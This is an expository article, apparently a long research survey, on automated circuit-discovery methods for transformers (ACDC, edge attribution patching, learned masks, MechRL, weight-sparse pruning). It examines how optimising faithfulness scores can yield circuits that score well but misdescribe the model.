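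Changing the search objective from maximising the logit difference to matching the model's didn't solve the problem. During one run of an early version, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with about 3.55 for the IOI circuit. When the circuit overshoots the model, a matching rule discards components that it would keep if the circuit fell short, so the result depends on the order in which components are tested. KL divergence avoids this because it can't overshoot. Even with KL, ACDC recovered the heads that work against the right answer only at very small thresholds.

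### Edge attribution patching

ACDC runs the model once for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates the effects of all the edges together. For an edge from u to v, the estimate is

(z′(u) − z(u)) · ∇L

Here z(u) is u's output on the clean prompt and z′(u) is its output on the counterfactual. L is a loss, such as the negative of the logit difference, and its gradient ∇L measures how fast L changes as v's input changes. EAP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to compute estimates for every edge in the graph. It then keeps the k edges whose estimates have the largest absolute values.

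The estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate as at the clean prompt. This assumption fails for KL divergence, which is at its minimum when nothing is ablated. Its gradient there is zero, so every edge gets an estimate of zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used task-specific scores.

Hanna and colleagues address flat gradients with a variant of EAP called EAP-IG (integrated gradients), which averages the gradient over several blends of the counterfactual and clean prompts, usually five. Suppose ablating an edge changes an activation from 2.0 to 0.5, and the gradients at the five blends are −0.5, −1.0, −0.5, 0 and 0, with the last taken at the clean prompt. EAP uses only that last gradient, so it multiplies the change of −1.5 by 0 and estimates no effect. EAP-IG multiplies the change by the average gradient, −0.4, and estimates that the loss would rise by 0.6. Because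 most of the blends have non-zero gradients, EAP-IG also works with KL divergence.

They then select edges greedily, using the absolute values of the estimates, and delete any node left without inputs or outputs. On a subject–verb agreement task, this deletion left nothing of EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge circuits, partly because many of the chosen heads had no incoming edges.

Neither version measures a circuit's score while choosing edges, so both optimize for it less than ACDC does. They also estimate each edge's effect with all the others intact, which hides redundancy between edges. On IOI with the logit difference, circuits from both methods levelled off at a score of about 0.6, while circuits built from measured single-edge effects soon passed 0.8. Some of the lost score is deliberate, since Hanna and colleagues note that picking only the edges that help would give better-performing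 circuits but leave out the parts of the mechanism that hurt performance.

EAP-IG's estimates correlated above 0.8 with measured effects on every task. Yet EAP-IG didn't rank the edges better overall than EAP, and its advantage was mostly in the top 50 or so edges. On one task, naming the category a word belongs to, EAP-IG with KL reached a perfect score within 2,000 edges, but circuits built from the measured effects did not. Hanna and colleagues see this as a reason for caution, because the circuit may have scored well by leaving out important heads that work against the answer.

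### Learned masks

A third approach gives every part of the model an adjustable dial and lets gradient descent set them all together. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, developed Subnetwork Probing to find out what linguistic information a model contains. The method multiplies each weight by a mask between 0 and 1 and trains the masks to minimise

task loss + λ · (expected number of non-zero masks)

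The coefficient λ sets the penalty for keeping a weight. It stays at zero for the first quarter of training and then rises, so training fits the masks to the task before it starts to shrink them.

The masks need to reach exactly 0 while remaining trainable. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) sets out how this works. For each mask, the method draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

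s = sigmoid((log(u / (1 − u)) + θ) / β)

where θ is the learned parameter and β controls how sharply s moves towards 0 or 1. It then stretches s to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and clips the result to between 0 and 1. A draw of s = 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0, while 0.95 becomes 1.04 and then 1. Many draws therefore switch a part fully off or on, but θ can still move smoothly.

Conmy and colleagues adapted this method to circuits. They masked components instead of weights, used KL divergence as the loss, and used each mask to blend the clean activation with the counterfactual one. At the end they rounded every mask to 0 or 1.

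*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) puts a blending mask of this kind on every edge. Training minimises the KL divergence plus a penalty that pushes towards a target sparsity, which rises during training. The method had trouble reaching small circuits with edge masks alone, so a second set of masks can switch off all the edges out of a component. Edges whose masks end above a cut-off such as 0.5 form the circuit.

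Training edge masks by gradient descent optimizes the score more strongly than any method described so far. Each step adjusts all the masks together to improve the score, so the search can keep edges that matter only in combination, which ACDC may miss. It can also find edges that compensate for one another's absence in ways that are unnecessary in the intact model. Training does not score the final circuit exactly, because it evaluates blends of clean and counterfactual activity, and rounding the masks produces a somewhat different circuit.

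Bhaskar and colleagues compared EAP, ACDC and Edge Pruning on a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, with each circuit keeping about 3.4% of the edges. Given 200 examples, EAP's circuit had a KL divergence of 3.47, ACDC's 0.92 and Edge Pruning's 0.25. Choosing at random between the two names would give a KL divergence of 0.69. EAP took 21 seconds, ACDC more than five hours and Edge Pruning 46 minutes. Edge Pruning also scaled to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges. It found a circuit of 1,041 edges that evaluated Boolean expressions with 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model.

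Unlike most earlier work, these tests used separate prompts for searching and testing, so Edge Pruning didn't win by memorising examples. But the search and the test used the same kind of ablation, and testing on new prompts can't reveal whether a circuit merely suits that ablation. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that a circuit with a perfect score may still misrepresent the model's computation. Conmy and colleagues found that Subnetwork Probing could, to some extent, improve the score even in networks whose weights they had reset.

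### MechRL

All these methods start afresh on each task. Khadka's MechRL instead uses reinforcement learning to train one policy (a network that chooses actions) to prune circuits for many tasks. It begins with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest. At each step the policy can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut every remaining edge out of one component, or stop. It can't restore an edge. After each cut, one forward pass measures f, the normalised KL score, where 1 is a perfect match.

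The reward comes from a quantity called the potential:

Φ = w(1 − k/K) − λ · max(0, τ − f)

- k is the number of edges left, and K is the number at the start, 3,000.
- f is the current score, and τ is the target score for the task.
- w is the weight on making the circuit small, which Khadka set to 1.
- λ is the weight on falling short of the target, which Khadka set to 5. It is unrelated to the λ in Subnetwork Probing, just as τ here is a target and not ACDC's threshold.

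The reward for each action is the change it makes in Φ. While f stays at or above τ, the second term is zero, so cutting N edges gives a reward of wN/K, or N/3,000. Cutting 30 edges gives 0.01, whether or not the intact model uses those edges. Once f is above τ, raising it further adds no direct reward, but it leaves room for later cuts.

Below the target, each loss of 0.01 in f brings a penalty of 0.05, which cutting 150 edges offsets. A policy can therefore miss the target and make up for it by cutting more edges. On a simple syllogism task, for example, the target τ was 0.93, and a policy with some extra training kept 290 edges at f = 0.92. The 2,710 cuts added about 0.90, and the shortfall subtracted only about 0.05.

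Khadka set τ for each task to the score of the full 3,000-edge set. Khadka trained the policy on twelve tasks, four variants each of IOI, greater-than and completing a Python function's documentation, then tested it on seven new tasks, with and without brief further training. To produce a circuit, MechRL runs the trained policy sixteen times and keeps the circuit with the highest f, which adds another round of selection on the score.

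### The methods compared on IOI

Khadka ran three of the methods on the same graph of GPT-2 small and looked for IOI circuits with f of at least 0.9:

| Method | Edges | f | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 211 | 0.90 | 11,918 |
| EAP-IG, using the logit difference | 1,000 | 0.91 | none after the initial estimates |
| EAP-IG, using KL divergence | 1,500 | 0.91 | none after the initial estimates |
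| MechRL | 1,123 | 0.96 | 2,528 |

Using its measurements, ACDC found a circuit about a fifth the size of EAP-IG's. Across ten tasks, it found the smallest circuit on nine, though sometimes by a small margin. On the tenth, recalling a country's capital, its score never rose above 0.72.

The comparison with ACDC puts MechRL at a disadvantage on circuit size. ACDC's entry is the smallest circuit to reach 0.9 across three thresholds, whereas MechRL's reward penalised it for scoring below the candidate set, which scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on the IOI variants. With a lower target, MechRL might have found a smaller circuit. However, its count of 2,528 passes excludes about 600,000 used to train the policy.

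Khadka attributes EAP-IG's large circuits to a weak correlation between its estimates and the true effects, citing Hanna and colleagues, but they reported a correlation above 0.8. Two more likely explanations are that EAP-IG ranks most edges no better than EAP, which Hanna and colleagues also found, and that its estimates ignore how edges interact.

ACDC also looks much better in Khadka's study than in the tests by Bhaskar and colleagues, where a circuit of roughly 1,100 edges did worse than choosing between the names at random. Khadka used only twenty prompt pairs per task, and the two studies built their counterfactuals differently. A small, uniform set of prompts probably helps a small circuit score well.

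### Checks against reward hacking

Reward hacking is earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Khadka recognises that a circuit can reach a high f this way, and ran three checks on the circuits for the seven new tasks:

- **Recovery of named components.** Earlier researchers had named the important heads, and sometimes MLPs, for six of the tasks. The circuits contained 42 of these 44 components.
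- **Necessity.** Ablating the circuit should destroy the behaviour. The resulting f was between −0.05 and 0.04.
- **Specificity.** A random set of edges of the same size should fail. It scored 0.00 on every task.

The circuits had 480 to 1,175 edges, and at that size recovering the named components may mean very little. Khadka doesn't report how often random circuits would recover them, or define what it takes for a circuit to contain a component. If one edge touching a head is enough, random circuits of this size would also recover nearly all the named heads. Each head in GPT-2 small touches 412 to 434 of the model's 32,491 edges, so a random draw of 480 edges would include about six that touch any given head, and would miss that head only about 0.2% of the time.

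A stricter definition that required both an incoming and an outgoing edge would make the check harder to pass by chance, especially for heads in the last layer, which have only two outgoing edges. MechRL's circuits are also not drawn at random, so they may concentrate on fewer components than random circuits would. Judging the result requires knowing how many of the model's 156 heads and MLPs each circuit contains, and that figure is missing. Finding all 7 named components would be impressive in a circuit of 20 components but unremarkable in one of 140.

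The specificity check is easy to pass because a random set of a few hundred edges is unlikely to carry a signal from input to output. Any circuit that a search has selected for its score should beat such a set, even if the circuit exploits the ablation. Random sets drawn from the 3,000 candidates would be harder to beat, but Khadka doesn't say where the random edges came from. Another task's circuit would be an even stronger comparison. When Li and Subramani made that comparison for circuits of heads and whole MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit did barely more damage than ablating another task's circuit.

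Tests of necessity have a similar weakness. Hanna and colleagues found that a circuit needed the edge from the input to the first MLP to score highly on subject–verb agreement. Ablating any large circuit that includes such an edge will probably break the model, whatever else the circuit contains.

A circuit can pass all the checks and still contain many unnecessary edges. On the simple syllogism task, the policy first returned a 1,175-edge circuit with f = 0.826, which recovered 5 out of 5 named components and passed both of the other checks. After the extra training, the policy found a 290-edge circuit with f = 0.92, so at least 885 edges in the first circuit were not needed for a higher score. Khadka also acknowledges that, because the candidate set is already so faithful, "any sufficiently large subgraph clears the target".

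Khadka's comparison with EAP-IG's ranking is more demanding. On nine of ten tasks, MechRL's circuit scored at least as well as the same number of top-ranked edges. Between 30% and 50% of its edges ranked below that cut-off, and deleting them lowered f on nine tasks, so the policy had clearly learned something the ranking lacked. But the policy was also trained on f, so these results show that it is better at raising the score. They don't show whether its circuits are better descriptions.

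### The earlier dispute over optimising the score

Researchers working on word-importance explanations, which mark the words that mattered to a text classifier, had already argued about searching directly for high scores. They commonly judged these explanations with two erasure scores. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the classifier's confidence after deleting the marked words, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall after deleting everything else, so lower is better. The two deletions correspond roughly to ablating a circuit and ablating its complement.

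Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, treated the choice of words as a search problem. Their best method, Parallel Local Search, starts from ten random sets of words and repeatedly tries a small change to each, keeping the change only if the score improves. They gave every method about 1,000 passes through the model per explanation. Parallel Local Search beat LIME, a standard method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses, by up to 20.8 points on comprehensiveness. Even trying random sets and keeping the best one, which requires no knowledge of how the classifier works, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

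Hase and colleagues were willing to optimise the scores only if the classifier had been trained on masked text. A text with most of its words masked is unlike anything in an ordinary classifier's training data, so the classifier's output may depend on accidents such as its random starting weights. They therefore trained classifiers on randomly masked copies of each text as well as on the originals. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and made the scores harder to raise, with random search losing up to 24 points of comprehensiveness. They argue that unfamiliar inputs had made the scores artificially easy to optimise, because it is easier to find a set of words that moves a classifier's confidence to 0 or 1 when it hasn't been trained on masked text.

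Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, defended optimisation more broadly. They argued that if a score really represents the quality of an explanation, there is no clear reason to use a method that doesn't search for the highest score. They ranked words with a beam search, which extends the ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. On film-review sentences, the search scored 0.720 on comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, compared with 0.649 for LIME, and took slightly less time.

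They then tested three versions of the Goodhart objection:

- **The search might have overfitted to its own score.** They tried four other scores. The search did best on one, needing to remove 25.2% of the words to change the classifier's decision, against 28.1% for LIME. It was competitive on two more, and they considered the fourth flawed because random explanations won.
- **The search might have found freak combinations of words.** They added random noise to the rankings. On some scores the search lost its advantage slightly faster than other methods did, but it still compared well under heavy noise.
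- **The search might have missed the real reasons.** They trained classifiers on altered texts in which only planted words predicted the label, then checked whether each method found those words. The search was more precise than LIME in one of six settings, equally precise in three and less precise in two.

Zhou and Shah concluded that these tests largely answered the objection. The planted-word test is the most informative of the three because the search had no access to the answers. The search did about as well as LIME on that test, so its performance did not collapse. But it was not consistently better at finding the right words, despite its clear lead on the erasure scores. The other four scores are weaker evidence because they also measure the effect of deleting words and may share the same faults.

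A year later, Hsia and colleagues showed that the scores could be raised without improving the explanations. They wrote a wrapper program that detects when words are missing and then gives answers that raise the score. With the wrapper, randomly chosen words got a combined score of 0.77 on film reviews, compared with 0.37 for LIME without it.

The wrapper changes the classifier, unlike Zhou and Shah's search, but in a second experiment Hsia and colleagues manipulated only the explanations. They targeted EVAL-X, an evaluation that shows the marked words to a separate model trained on randomly masked texts. They took the classifier's predicted label and marked the words in the text that were most typical of that label in the training data. With ten words marked, the evaluating model predicted the correct label 83.7% of the time, and with a hundred it nearly matched the original classifier's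 accuracy of 92.5%. The explanations used no information about how the classifier had reached its decision, so the score was an unreliable target for a search even though the evaluating model had been trained on inputs of this kind.

Circuit searches have the same problem with unfamiliar inputs, but the remedy Hase and colleagues proposed is hard to apply because training a language model to work with most of its edges ablated would change the circuits researchers want to find. Hsia and colleagues object to a related retraining method because the retrained model is no longer the one being explained. Resampling is milder but solves only part of the problem.

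The reassuring results of Zhou and Shah also come from a much smaller search than a search for circuits. Their sentences averaged 19 words, which gives about 500,000 possible sets of words to mark, while GPT-2 small has roughly 2^32,000 possible circuits. A circuit search therefore has far more room to find candidates that suit the ablation. Their argument for optimising a good score also applies to circuits, but so does their most informative test, which compares the search's result with an answer that was not available to the search.

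## Pruned circuits that score well but misdescribe the model

Large networks contain so many subnetworks that some will score well by chance, even in an untrained network. A search can therefore return a circuit that scores well but misdescribes the model.

### Good subnetworks in random networks

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, gave image classifiers random weights and looked for subnetworks that classify well without any training. To see why these should exist, take a trained network that does the task well. Let q be the probability that a given subnetwork of the random network has weights close enough to the trained ones to be equally accurate. This probability is extremely small, but it isn't zero. If the random network contains S subnetworks, the probability that none of them is close enough is effectively

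(1 − q)^S

S grows very quickly as the network gets wider, so the probability falls towards zero. If q were one in a trillion and S were ten trillion, the probability would be about 0.005%. The formula treats the subnetworks as independent, although they share weights. Ramanujan and colleagues use it only to build intuition about infinitely wide networks.

They also found such subnetworks in practice. Their search gives each weight a priority, keeps the highest-priority weights in each layer, and trains only the priorities, not the weights. In a randomly weighted Wide ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the search found a subnetwork that was somewhat smaller than a trained ResNet-34 and did as well on the ImageNet benchmark.

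A random network can't recognise images, so a subnetwork that recognises them doesn't describe what the full network does. The search built a classifier by choosing which weights to keep. Learned masks choose parts of a language model in much the same way, which may be why Conmy and colleagues could improve the score even after resetting a model's weights. But the ImageNet subnetworks are far too large for anyone to read, so they aren't evidence that small circuits can arise by accident.

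A toy model suggests how often that could happen. Suppose 20 components each add a number to the logit difference. The numbers have mixed signs, a root-mean-square of 1, and a sum of 2. A circuit is any subset of the components, with the rest set to zero, and it scores well if its sum is close to 2.

The 20 components have 2^20, or 1,048,576, subsets. The subset sums average 1, because each component belongs to half of the subsets, and have a standard deviation of √(20/4), or about 2.24. If the sums roughly follow a normal distribution, about 0.65% of them, or 6,800 subsets, fall within 1% of the full total of 2. Among the 15,504 subsets with exactly five members, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 1.98, so about 90 come within 1%. Each of these circuits seems to explain the model's output with a quarter of the components, although the model uses all 20.

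Testing on more prompts removes many accidental matches. If the contributions on a second prompt were independent of those on the first, we would expect fewer than one five-member subset to match on both. With 1,000 components of the same typical size and the same total, it would take about 100 independent prompts to eliminate accidental matches among subsets of every size, but only about ten to eliminate them among ten-member subsets. A search limited to small circuits is therefore less likely to find an accidental match. But prompts in a circuit task often share a template, so 100 of them may provide far fewer than 100 independent tests.

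The search's goal matters even more. If a circuit only has to favour the right answer at least as strongly as the model does, its sum can be 2 or more, and about 3,500 of the five-member subsets qualify instead of 90. A search that minimises task errors without comparing the circuit to the model uses a similarly loose rule.

### Circuits from weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a search of this kind in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, on models they had trained to be easy to interpret. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Nearly all the weights in an ordinary, dense transformer are nonzero, but in their sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was, so each neuron had few connections.

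They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Their nodes are much smaller than attention heads. A node can be a single neuron, a channel inside a head, or a point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge.

To find the circuit for a task, they prune the model:

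1. Train an on-or-off mask for every node, much as in Subnetwork Probing, to minimise the task loss plus a penalty on circuit size. A node that is off takes its mean activation over the pretraining data.
2. Find the number of nodes that just reaches a target loss, usually 0.15.
3. Fit a scale and a shift to the final logits, because the pruned models are often poorly calibrated.

The task loss is the cross-entropy, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the circuit gives to the right token. A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a p of about 0.86. The loss rewards right answers but doesn't compare the circuit with the intact model. The method also applies a lot of optimisation pressure. Gao and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each model and task, using 256 pruning runs each time.

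They chose mean ablation partly because patching from a paired prompt misses whatever the two prompts share. In one task, where the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string, patching would miss the part of the circuit that copies the variable's name. In early experiments, circuits found with patching reached good scores much more easily but were unsatisfying on inspection.

At any given task loss, circuits from the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another indicates by its sign whether the mark is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

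Some of the evidence for these circuits goes beyond the loss. Ablating a circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on its task. The team also spent about a day studying each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. One determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. If the model works this way, a very long list should dilute the signal, and the unpruned model did make more mistakes on long lists. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list also caused errors, as this mechanism implies. These successful predictions are better evidence than a low loss because the search never optimised for them.

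Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits aren't fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps activations the explanation treats as interchangeable. They argue that mean ablation is still unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because pushing activations outside their normal range should hurt performance much more often than it helps. That is probably true of ablations chosen at random; in the toy model, over 99% of five-member subsets miss the total by more than 1%. But a search looks for the exceptions, so the effect of a typical ablation is weak evidence about the one it selects.

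### Testing the circuits in a replication

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on a smaller scale and then tested whether the circuits describe the models. Drori did this in the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research scheme run by the AI company Anthropic, and published it on the forum LessWrong. The replication used one dense and three sparse transformers, each with two layers, trained on simple English stories. It covered three tasks:

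- **Pronouns.** Complete "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or the same sentence about Mia with "she".
- **Simplified IOI.** Complete "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him", the pronoun that matches the first name.
- **Questions.** Decide whether a sentence ends with a question mark or a full stop.

Gao's main result mostly held. All the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on the first two tasks, and two of the sparse models did on the questions task, though by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked easy to interpret. But Drori used zero ablation instead of mean ablation, because zero ablation usually gave smaller circuits at the same loss.

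Drori changed the answers in the pronouns task to test whether pruning could produce a mechanism that the model doesn't have. The correct next word became "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, so a correct completion read "when rita went to the woods, when". A circuit of about 30 nodes solved this nonsense task with a reported accuracy of more than 95%. The real pronouns task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

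The nonsense circuit probably uses some of the model's real computation, since it has to distinguish male names from female ones, which the model also does for the real task. The false part is the connection from gender to "is" and "when". The circuit would probably do badly on a score based on KL divergence, because there is no reason to expect the intact model to complete the sentences that way. The result is therefore evidence mainly against pruning on task loss.

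Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found something similar in image-classifying vision transformers. Each circuit had to recognise one class of image. Zhang trained some circuits to give that class's label to images from an unrelated class, a rule the model doesn't follow. These circuits kept 19% of the nodes and reached 92.9% accuracy on new images. When Zhang relabelled images at random, accuracy on new images stayed near chance, at 52.5%. Pruning can evidently produce a false rule from features the model already has, but the circuits can't generalise when the labels follow no rule. Training the circuits to reproduce the model's own decisions removes the reward for false rules.

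Drori's other findings come from tasks that the model does perform, where a circuit can give the same answers as the model without working the same way. In one pronouns circuit, all the attention nodes belong to a single head, which in the intact model attends strongly from the last word to the name. The circuit contains no query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. It shows which head carries the information but leaves out what makes that head attend to the name.

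Uniform attention also weakens the name's signal. A head that attends equally to eight tokens passes the signal on at an eighth of the strength it would have if the head attended only to the name. A later part of the circuit may therefore have to amplify it.

Some nodes changed roles after pruning. In a circuit for the simplified IOI task, one early node responded negatively to female names, whereas in the intact model it responded positively to male names. This may only be a shift in its baseline, since the node's value is higher for male names in both cases. Two other examples are harder to explain this way:

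- In another IOI circuit, a node's activation at the last word depended on the gender of the first name, and the node helped to choose the pronoun. In the intact model, its activation at the last word didn't depend on the first name at all.
- In a questions circuit, one node separated questions from statements and suppressed the question mark after statements or questions accordingly. In the intact model, its activation at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question.

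These are concrete cases of what Geng and colleagues call context distortion.

The last test used prompts that the search hadn't seen. For the simplified IOI task, Drori pruned only on prompts whose two names had opposite genders. A circuit can solve all of these by matching the pronoun to the first name, which is the right rule, or by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. The two rules give different answers only when both names have the same gender. For "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the right rule gives "him" and the wrong one gives "her".

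Drori ran the pruning 100 times on one sparse model, with different starting masks and data orders, and kept the 77 circuits with a loss below 0.15. On same-gender prompts, the intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, compared with 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts. Many of the 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, which means they had learned the wrong rule.

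A KL score on the same pruning prompts probably wouldn't have helped much, because both rules give the model's usual answer on them. Drori concludes that the model must use the right rule. It clearly does for the most part, but the drop from 0.89 to 0.81 suggests that the second name may influence it slightly. If so, some of the wrong circuits may have isolated a real but minor part of the computation.

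### Normalisation can amplify a weak signal

Drori identified one way a few nodes can have the effect of many. Transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each component and again before the final logits. If pruning shrinks the stream, normalisation divides it by a smaller number, so whatever is left becomes larger.

Suppose one direction in the final residual stream favours the right answer, and everything else in the stream is at right angles to it. The stream's overall size is then the square root of the sum of the two squares. Normalisation divides by this size, apart from a constant. The numbers are invented:

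| Run | Towards the answer | Everything else | Divisor | Signal after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 6.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 0.60 |
| Circuit with a tenth of both | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Circuit with less of everything else | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| The same circuit with the full model's divisor | 0.6 | 0.45 | 10.0 | 0.06 |

A circuit with a tenth of the model's signal can therefore produce the same logits. If it also drops some unrelated activity, it can favour the right answer more strongly than the model does. Drori confirmed that the residual stream before the final normalisation was smaller in the pruned models than in the originals.

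Gao and colleagues also fit a scale to the final logits, which can also amplify the circuit's output. They say it is unclear whether this step is justified in general. In the bracket-counting circuit, they rescaled two nodes by hand to make up for components they had removed. They tested one of these changes in the full model by replacing the removed activity with a rescaled copy of the activity they had kept. This raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they set the removed activity to zero, so the removed part seemed mostly redundant.

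To block the amplification, Drori froze normalisation. This means running the intact model on each batch of prompts, saving every divisor and reusing them in the pruned model. Circuits then needed many more nodes to reach a given loss, which suggests that the smaller circuits had depended on amplification.

Freezing didn't reliably make the circuits follow the right rule. Circuits pruned with frozen normalisation did better than ordinary ones on same-gender prompts in the larger of two sparse models, but worse in the smaller one. Freezing limits how much a circuit can amplify its signal but gives the search no information about which rule the model uses, so this isn't so surprising. Luck may also have played a part, because Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and reused them for all 100 runs, so one unlucky choice could have affected every run.

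Zhang found that vision circuits relied on the same amplification. Freezing normalisation lowered the accuracy of circuits trained on labels by 22.6 percentage points in a dense model and by 11.3 points in a model with 90% of its weights removed. The dense model's circuits depended more on rescaling, so rescaling can distort comparisons of circuit size between dense and sparse models.

Using frozen divisors during training caused problems too. Mean ablation sometimes made the activations much larger than usual, and dividing them by the intact model's smaller divisor produced numbers too large for the computer to handle. Nine of the circuits collapsed to zero nodes. Zhang instead divided by the larger of the intact model's divisor and the circuit's own. This prevents amplification but still lets normalisation shrink unusually large activations.

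### Removed components can cancel out

A circuit can also score well because the components outside it cancel one another. In the toy model, any five components that add up to 2 leave out fifteen that add up to zero, although most of those fifteen are individually far from zero.

Suppose component A adds 3 to the logit difference, B subtracts 3 and C adds 2. The full model's logit difference is 2, and C alone reproduces it exactly. But A and B each affect the output. Ablating only A changes the logit difference from 2 to −1, and ablating only B changes it to 5. A search that favors small circuits will remove both, because together they add nodes to the circuit without improving its score.

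The usual test of necessity doesn't catch this. Ablating C leaves A and B, which add up to zero, so the behaviour disappears and C looks like the whole mechanism. In a purely additive model, if a circuit reproduces the full output, everything outside it must add up to zero. Ablating the circuit therefore always destroys the behaviour, and the test adds no information. Real transformers aren't additive, so the test does provide some information about them, but Gao and colleagues' necessity results rule out fewer wrong circuits than they might seem to.

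This kind of cancellation is plausible in language models, since Wang and colleagues' naive IOI circuit scored well without the attention heads that lower the logit of the correct name.

A commenter on Drori's post reported similar problems with pruning in parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simpler parts. They argued that if the graph is large enough, a search can produce almost any result with very few nodes by removing important components whose effects cancel. They recommended ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the discarded components instead of all of them at once. In the example, ablating A without B would expose the problem.

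Drori has some indirect evidence of missing components. In one check, Drori ranked nodes by how much the loss rose when each was ablated on its own, then counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit examined contained few of them. Cancellation would produce this result, but there is a less worrying explanation. Many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no obvious meaning, and Drori suspects that they mostly keep activations within their normal range, much as a constant offset would. Leaving such nodes out of an explanation may do little harm.

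### Whether pruning or sparse training is at fault

Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is worthwhile. Drori also criticises the post's switch to zero ablation, which looked like an improvement because it gave smaller circuits at the same loss. Mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though the pronouns circuit would have needed about 100 nodes instead of about 10. Choosing an ablation because it gives smaller circuits is also a way of optimising the score.

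These results apply only to a limited extent to the original circuits, because Gao and colleagues used larger models and mean ablation, and Drori's post doesn't repeat its main tests with mean ablation. In another comment on the post, someone who appears to be on Gao's team said that mean ablation had generally given smaller circuits in their experiments, the opposite of what Drori found. The commenter welcomed the work, called the evidence that nodes change roles "very crisp" and was surprised by the effect of normalisation. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still says that the work validates its circuits "with considerable rigor".

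That description fits the circuits the team analysed by hand better than the rest. In the circuit for closing strings, for example, the attention head's query seems to be constant. Gao's team fixed it at a constant value in the full model and measured the loss on ordinary text. This raised the loss about 18% as much as setting the query to zero did, so treating the query as constant is a good approximation but not an exact one. Checks like this test the intact model directly. The 16-fold size comparison used circuits pruned automatically on all the tasks, and Drori suggests repeating it with a pruning method that selects for faithfulness.

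The node counts are also somewhat reassuring, because circuit size seems to carry some information about what the model does. If pruning could build any mechanism equally easily, the nonsense task shouldn't have needed three times as many nodes as the real one. But this is only one nonsense task, and a 30-node circuit for a real task wouldn't look suspiciously large. Interpreting a circuit's size requires comparing it with results from false tasks and scrambled networks.

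Another commenter questioned how much we can learn about trained networks from random ones. Someone who searches through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will eventually find a usable screw, but a screw's shape can still be evidence of its purpose. Similarly, accidental matches in random networks show that a good score isn't enough to identify the real mechanism, but a circuit from a trained model may still be that mechanism.

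Zhang's results suggest that a better pruning method can find useful circuits. Zhang trained circuits on the model's own decisions and limited amplification, then removed 70% of the weights from the full vision model, which damaged its recognition of some classes. Restoring the removed weights inside a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, measured by the total drop in log-probability across 100 classes, while restoring the same number elsewhere undid at most 42%. The mask training never used this damage, so the test supports the circuits independently of their score. It doesn't establish that every node belongs in them, though. Two extractions with the images in the same order produced circuits of similar size that shared only 65% of their combined nodes.

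Some evidence for sparse training also comes from work that doesn't involve pruned circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights from the models' MLP layers. They ablated a weight, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate descriptions of what those places had in common. Each description was a short program for predicting where the weight should matter.

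To score a description, they restored the weight only in the places where the description predicted it would matter, then only in the remaining places. A description passed if the first test recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and the second recovered at most 25%. It also had to cover no more than half of the text, because a description that covers all of it would not explain anything. They kept the best description for each weight and tested it again on new text. The strictest count includes only weights whose descriptions did reliably well on average across ten new samples.

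| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Reliable across ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

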